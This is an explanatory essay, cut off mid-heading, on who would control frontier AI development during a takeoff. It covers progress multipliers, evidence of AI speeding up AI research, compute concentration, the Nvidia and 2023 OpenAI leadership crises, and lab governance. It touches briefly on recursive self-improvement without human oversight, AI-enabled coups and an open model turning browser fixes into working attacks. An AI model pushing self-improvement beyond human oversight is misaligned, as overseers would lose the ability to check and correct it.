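# Who would control AI development during a takeoff: companies, political factions and the risk of handovers of power

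## What a takeoff is and who could control one

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows far faster than before, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. The idea is decades old. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which smarter machines get ever faster at making themselves smarter, and that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected something similar between 2005 and 2030. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had stated in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

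Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, build models that are at or near the state of the art, and only a few officials have much power over those companies. If several years of progress happened in one year, the people who held those posts that year would make decisions that would otherwise have fallen to a succession of people. Who holds the posts, and when they change hands, could therefore matter more in a takeoff than in ordinary times.

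### Automated AI research

Work on a large model runs in a cycle. Someone proposes a change, writes the code, launches a training run, watches it, reads the results and decides what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems carry out some or all of these steps. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how this creates a feedback loop. When a lab hands part of the work to its AI, the next, stronger model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI designs and builds its own successor with no human involved.

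No lab has reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that required writing code to run finished models.

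People who expect a takeoff often make other predictions about AI too. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the belief that AI will soon automate its own development from the beliefs that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans and that such systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. A takeoff requires only the first. A lab could advance quickly while hospitals, factories and ministries changed slowly, and it would still matter who controlled the lab.

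### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is the number of months of AI progress at the old pace that fit into one calendar month of a takeoff. The formula is:

calendar time × progress multiplier = progress at the old pace

Three months at a multiplier of 10 produce 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. If the multiplier changes from month to month, each month is multiplied by its own figure, so one month at 2, one at 5 and one at 10 add up to 17 months of progress.

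Any such figure depends on the baseline and on how progress is measured. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, in effect sets a threshold at a multiplier of two. Its baseline is the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup must plausibly come from automation rather than extra computing power. The multiplier applies only to AI progress. Elections, court cases and budget rounds would still run at their usual pace, so at a multiplier of 10, a year-long lawsuit would span ten years of progress at the baseline pace.

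### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The most direct evidence on the multiplier comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, twelve months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before. METR was confident that growth in training compute (the chips and data centres used for it) did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

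The guess is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the headline number also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic's break in trend may also be the same one-off jump that OpenAI's models made a year earlier. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained at scale by trial and error.

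A second body of evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The standard measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next in a text it had not seen, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

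METR's analysts then fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The step from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and takes just under one at the later rate.

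This is not a progress multiplier of seven, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of OpenAI's other progress between 2023 and 2025 also did not show up in loss, so the flat part of the curve makes those years look slower than they were.

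The cause of the bend is also disputed. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute. It gives automation less credit, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then put the accumulated research and compute to use all at once. That account fits the timing well. The loss figures are good evidence that one ingredient of capability improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that a feedback loop caused the improvement.

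Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but calculates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simpler model than Naam's, each unit of progress speeds up research enough to yield a further *r* units. The gains continue indefinitely if *r* is 1 or more, but if *r* is below 1 they shrink with every round and the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*). A loop five to ten times too weak has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so one unit of progress leads to a total of about 1.1 to 1.25 units.

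Naam expects a weak loop mainly because of diminishing returns, with each advance harder to find than the last and requiring more compute and money. Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but METR's findings have since undercut that argument. The argument about diminishing returns still holds, because a lab can double its pace once without being able to double it again. Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that, according to records from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI can handle are much shorter than popular forecasts imply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI went from useless to superhuman in mathematics within about three years and that AI research is similar work.

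The evidence does not settle whether a runaway takeoff is close, but the question of control may not depend on that. Even a constant twofold speedup in AI progress, which is near METR's central estimate for one company, would fit eight years of progress into a four-year presidential term.

### The levers of control

A lever of control is a means of directing AI development, such as ownership, control of compute, law, contracts or access to models. In the United States, where most frontier labs are based, different people hold different levers.

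| Holder | What the holder can do | What limits the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and boards | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive; approve funding, mergers and listings | Reliance on executives for information; voting rules |
| Chief executives | Decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it | Need for money, compute and staff |
| Staff | Do the research; refuse, resign or speak out | Confidentiality terms; replacement by AI |
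| Chip and cloud suppliers | Decide who gets compute, when and at what price | Need for customers; export rules |
| President and agencies | Grant permits and contracts, restrict exports, start state projects | Statutes, budgets, courts, the end of a term |
| Congress | Pass laws, grant or withhold money, summon witnesses | Need for majorities; slow procedure |
| Courts | Block or uphold what companies and officials do | Dependence on someone bringing a case |
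| Voters | Replace the president and members of Congress | Fixed election dates; no direct say over companies |

An actor can control part of AI development without being able to decide the outcome. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier labs to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. The labs control their own training runs, but Nvidia sells chips to their competitors, and Trump directs the agencies that could make a slowdown binding or undermine it.

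Owners and securities law influence the same decisions. Anthropic says in its listing documents that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The same post predicted that the legal quiet period after the listing would probably keep Anthropic from publishing its loss figures until 14 December. Anthropic's chief science officer published the loss curve on 4 December, so the quiet period was less restrictive than it appeared.

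Staff are the group whose leverage a takeoff itself would weaken. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A company that can spare that many people has less to fear from a walkout. The concern about AI-enabled coups rests on the same substitution, with a small group using AI for work that once needed many willing people.

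### What the holder could change

Control of a lab most immediately affects how fast and how carefully it develops AI. Whoever runs the lab decides whether to use a finished model to develop its successor immediately or to test it first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects alignment and monitoring to progress too slowly to allow labs to accelerate pretraining as much as they could. He proposes common limits that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A lab that had to stop pretraining could switch to reinforcement learning instead. Somebody has to choose the measure and enforce it, and a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would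 choose differently from one who does not.

Relations with other states also depend on who is in charge. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht warns that governments without advanced AI may see its development as a threat to their survival, and that some might strike first, as Germany did in 1914 out of fear of Russia's growing strength. A president can increase that fear by restricting exports and speaking of a race, or reduce it with a credible offer to share benefits or accept mutual limits. Rivalry also affects safety. In the scenarios imagined in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, geopolitical competition encourages developers to take superficial shortcuts.

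Control of a takeoff includes deciding who gets to use the strongest systems and who receives the income from them. Insiders get access first. Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and employees using the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, although such self-reports are a rough guide. Internationally, Leicht expects states to withhold model weights (the files that contain a trained model), chips and military capabilities. At home, whoever controls the systems decides whether displaced workers get more than a promise of general prosperity. As a warning of how workers might respond, Leicht points to the American longshoremen's union, which defeated port automation despite its potential gains, and the white-collar workers threatened by AI are richer and far more numerous than the longshoremen.

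The last effect of speed is that later leaders can reverse fewer decisions. Some decisions are irreversible at any speed, such as releasing model weights on the internet, while others, such as a tax, can normally be repealed by Congress. At a multiplier of 10, twenty years of progress happen in the two years between congressional elections, and whatever developed in that time may be impossible to dismantle. A leader could also use those two years for entrenchment, which means making a later loss of power unlikely. Successful entrenchment would lead to power concentration, a state in which very few people can make decisions that others cannot block or reverse.

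### The view that nobody is really in control

Who holds office may not matter, because competition and events may constrain every leader in the same way. On this view, a chief executive who slows down loses customers and staff to a rival, and a president who restrains domestic labs lets another country take the lead. The recent record gives this some support. OpenAI pulled ahead after its jump in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Events can also limit what leaders can do. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear power stalled in the United States and the Soviet government grew wary of it, though both superpowers had strong strategic reasons to continue.

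How strongly competition constrains a leading lab depends on its capability lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If two labs start level and one then does research at 10 times the old pace for three months, the other needs three months to reach the same point if it has automated its research to the same degree, and thirty if it still works at the old pace. Competition is therefore a strong constraint while several labs automate together and a weak one if a single lab does so first and keeps its methods secret. Public reaction to an accident has a similar weakness, since it takes weeks or months to turn into policy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that an explosion is near, expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research and regards this as essential for keeping control. If Narayanan is right, most of the levers will stay roughly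 as strong as they are now.

We can compare cases as different as a boardroom dispute and a presidential inauguration by asking three questions. The first is who held which lever, in practice as well as on paper. The second is how quickly control could shift to someone else, measured both in days and in how much progress AI would make in those days during a takeoff. The third is what could check the holder, such as a court, a supplier, a rival, the staff or an election, and whether it could act before the decision became irreversible.

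## How concentrated frontier AI development is in 2026

Seven companies have a good claim to be frontier labs in late 2026. Five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are Chinese. The cutoff is a matter of judgement. The definition in *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, includes both the developers with the most compute and those with less compute whose models are competitive. Alibaba has nearly as good a claim based on model performance, since its best model scored level with Z.ai's in the spring.

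### How far ahead the leader is

The lead in public models is small, and the leader changes often. *Four frontier launches in eight days*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026, reported that six labs had a model above 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Before June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one. Anthropic scored 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI 54, and Meta and Z.ai 51 each.

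Google was not among the six, but its Gemini 4 Carbon led the index by early November, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had earlier tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, as Artificial Analysis found in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's lead in November depended on how much computation a user was willing to pay for. With Fable 5.2 one notch below its maximum setting, the top models tied at 62, as thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

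Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, another composite of many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155. The four-point gap between first and fourth equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate. The error ranges of all four scores overlap, so even the order is uncertain. These rankings also leave out models that labs have not released.

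### Shares of compute

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a 100% share, so the index is 100² = 10,000. With five companies at 20% each, it is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the index rises when the largest company takes share from the others, even if no company leaves the market.

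The shares below come from compute estimates for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates are in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and cover research, training and running models for customers.

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
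| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100 | about 2,220 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that five labs with these shares are as concentrated as about 4.5 equal-sized companies, so compute is spread fairly evenly among them. The estimate for DeepMind is the least certain, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of the range, the index is about 2,450.

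The choice of market affects the result far more than these errors do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reference estimate of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI has 11% of that total, and the five labs together have 38%. Their squared shares then add up to only about 325, and the other users would add little if they are numerous and small. Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, open models and the products of smaller developers. A lab with enough money or a government with enough authority could redirect some of it.

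Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. The other three held about 36% between them, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for owners cannot be much below 1,150, even if those three held equal shares.

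### Revenue and spending

Frontier AI development seems likely to become more concentrated, given how much the leading companies earn and spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, triple its 2025 figure, and few newcomers could raise that much. Across the industry, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, and the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

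AI companies use revenue to buy compute, which helps them produce the next model. Epoch AI considers a deliberately naive case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their joint share would then grow by a third annually, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five. But before then, the two labs would start to run out of chips to rent from others, and their growth would depend on how fast the industry could build new ones.

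### Why the number of companies can mislead

Most of these labs do not control the machines they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies two of DeepMind's main rivals. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. If we count Colossus 1 as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's and change nothing else, Anthropic's share rises to 24%, SpaceXAI's falls to 5%, and the index rises from 2,220 to about 2,360. There are still five companies, but Anthropic now does a good part of its research in a data centre owned by a competitor, which could decline to renew the lease.

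Cloud companies also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres. A lab may earn revenue from that compute without being able to switch it to research, and how analysts count it can change the lab's estimated total compute by 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Being unable to switch it would matter in a takeoff, when a lab would want to move as many chips as possible from serving customers to improving its models.

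Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than AI development. The labs run mostly on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. An earthquake or blockade that stopped its factories would hit every American lab at once, even if the existing chips were evenly divided among them.

### Jensen Huang's exit and return at Nvidia

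Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive on 11 or 12 November 2026 (reports differ) and put the finance chief, Colette Kress, in temporary charge. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) describes this as an ouster. According to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. Jones said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 22 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

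The public knows only part of what changed the directors' minds in those five days. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that an open letter supporting Huang drew more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. The directors met Huang and said they were satisfied with his candour. They also received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and concluded that his return posed no risk to national security, according to the company statement in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Nvidia did not name the officials. President Trump said on 23 November that he had spoken to Huang the night before and that he believed his own intervention had mattered. The call took place on the day of the vote, but that alone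 does not establish that he swayed the directors.

Several other claims were still allegations when Huang returned. News reports tied him to a woman whom American intelligence officials describe as a recruit of China's spy agency. NPR could not confirm those reports, and the board was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. Trump wrote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence that Huang broke the law, but the attorney general had made no formal statement. Huang agreed to take questions from members of Congress behind closed doors in early December about Nvidia's role in alleged chip smuggling to China. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was a major Nvidia customer and says its business is lawful. California's attorney general served Nvidia with a subpoena, which demands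 information and is not an accusation.

The Commerce Department administers the export rules that Nvidia must obey. On 16 November it had tightened them to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Democrats wanted to know what part the administration had played in Huang's return. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to name the officials who had given the board input and to disclose what they had said. She also wanted Huang and the board to answer for Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Her questions did not establish that anyone had acted improperly. Nvidia did not name the people who spoke to the board, so outsiders could not tell whether they included Commerce officials.

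Nvidia's directors had sole formal authority over who ran the company, but they reversed their decision in less than a week, while employees, investors and the president all pressed for the reversal. Nvidia's shares rose by roughly a third on the news, which suggests investors thought a lot depended on one person. Huang was away for ten or eleven days, during which the industry's main chip supplier had only a caretaker in charge. At a progress multiplier of 10, that absence would span more than three months of AI progress.

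### Would a takeoff widen the lead?

Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its AI becomes able to do the research, and its progress multiplier jumps to 10. A rival working at the old pace reaches the same point three months later, by which time the leader has made 30 months of progress at that pace. If the rival's multiplier then also jumps to 10, it remains three calendar months behind, but that gap now represents ten times as much progress as before.

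The same holds for followers who copy instead of doing their own research. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At a multiplier of 10, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, or about 47 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are 32 points apart. To keep the gap at its present size, followers would have to cut the lag to about 12 days.

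The present lag may also be longer than four months. The average gap was 8 points, which takes nearly seven months to cover at the trend rate, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to advance about that far from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. For hacking skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, and an October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven.

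Dangerous abilities have become publicly available despite a lag of that length. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model in those October tests, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

Over the past year, trailing labs have mostly been able to catch up with the leader. Despite the speedup that METR found at Anthropic, OpenAI caught up in September and Google moved ahead by early November. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they move between labs. In 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages. By April 2026 Meta had a model within a few points of the frontier, though it had also put far more compute into the effort.

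But during those months the leading labs sold access to their best models or to something close to them. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, works only if the follower can query the stronger model. Labs have begun to restrict that access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, only to approved security customers. A lab would have more reason to hold back its best system during a takeoff, both for safety and because using the system for research would be worth more than selling access to it. The average open-weight lag had already grown slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

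A leak or theft of model weights would close the gap in a day, but not for long. At a multiplier of 10, a stolen model is ten months out of date after one month. The thief also needs chips to run it. So far, a large advantage in compute has produced only a modest lead. American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and are about seven months ahead, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. But during that period people did most of the research, and their ideas spread through papers, products and job changes. Once AI does the research, compute determines how many researchers a lab has. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model and a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers.

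## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and who commands an AI company

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within five days. Only the board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it gave in to pressure from employees and Microsoft, a business partner. This is still the clearest case of a fight for control inside a frontier lab.

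### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed both, and investors could not vote for its directors. Most directors were independent and held no equity, so that they could put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

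The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, was another. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so without Altman's or Brockman's support, all four had to agree to dismiss Altman.

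The directors removed Altman on Friday 17 November. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they no longer had confidence in him, but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as an employee, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and helped to supply its computing power, said it remained committed to Murati and her team, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Brockman resigned that day. Three more people also resigned, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research and now OpenAI's chief scientist.

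Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to reverse the decision. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati joined them. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to quit unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

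Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The dismissal was lawful. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated it for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the directors could not make anyone keep working with them. Employees could resign, and Microsoft could move its support elsewhere. Other investors were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they had little reason to go ahead if Altman and most of the staff were gone.

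The threats from the staff and from Microsoft strengthened each other. Researchers who leave a lab normally lose the chips and models they work with, but Microsoft could offer both, because it owned the data centres and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft, in turn, lacked the people who knew how to build OpenAI's next model. If the directors had held out, they would probably have governed a nearly empty company while its former staff continued much the same research at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

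The directors may have failed partly because of how they handled the firing. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and never published a case against Altman. A board that had secured a replacement, a supplier and a convincing explanation in advance might have won. The Nvidia case is some evidence against this, because Nvidia's board gave investors a reason and still reversed itself within days, though it may have been responding to new information as well as pressure.

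Many employees stood to make a great deal of money from the planned share sale, so they were not neutral judges of who should run OpenAI. Their letter shows that almost all of them preferred Altman's return to the alternative, but not how much of that preference came from trust in him, distrust of the board or the value of their shares.

OpenAI changed its chief executive three times in five days, and for part of that time it was unclear whether the staff would obey the person formally in charge. At a progress multiplier of 10, those five days would include seven weeks of AI progress.

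### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control.

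The Foundation owns only 26% of the company, but it also holds a special share that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board, as a July commentary in Fortune (2026) explained. If the directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them with people who would.

The Foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. At the recapitalisation, every Foundation director but one, including Altman, also had a vote on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as an observer. OpenAI said a second director would move to the same position within a year. The overlap avoids the kind of split that occurred in 2023, when a board with little stake in the business confronted those who ran it. But it leaves the Foundation with very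 few directors who could judge the company's decisions without having taken part in them.

Some of the Foundation's powers exist because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them. They supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the result, lists several of the terms. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the company must consider only the mission, not profit. Kolter's committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release. The power to halt a release matters for a takeoff because the committee can use it without first replacing the chief executive. Its members would still depend on the company's staff to tell them what a new model can do.

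Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to undo the arrangement in court. In 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

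On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk promised to appeal. According to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge had already said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. That makes a reversal less likely. The verdict left Altman in place and the 2025 structure intact, but for almost two years a rival's lawsuit could have led to the head of a frontier lab being replaced.

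### Who can remove the head of each lab

At most of the other American labs, control depends on classes of shares with different voting rights. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of these shares then has this part of the vote:

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

The result passes one half once *f* exceeds 1/11. A founder with a little over 9% of the shares can therefore choose the whole board, even if every other shareholder objects.

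| Lab | Person in charge | Who chooses the directors | How the person could lose the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board dismisses him, or the Foundation replaces the board with one that will |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes decide the rest | Four directors vote to dismiss him |
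| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Alphabet's management or board replaces him |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | The board dismisses him, but he can then replace the board |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, as head of SpaceX | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | In practice, only with his own consent |

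Hassabis has the weakest formal position of the five. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, so it can replace him as it would the head of any other division. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, but if they vote together they can choose the board that supervises Hassabis's superiors.

Nobody holds comparable authority over Zuckerberg or Musk. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk. No shareholder vote can remove either man against his will. Their directors can advise or resign, and regulators, courts, lenders and staff can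 still constrain both men.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

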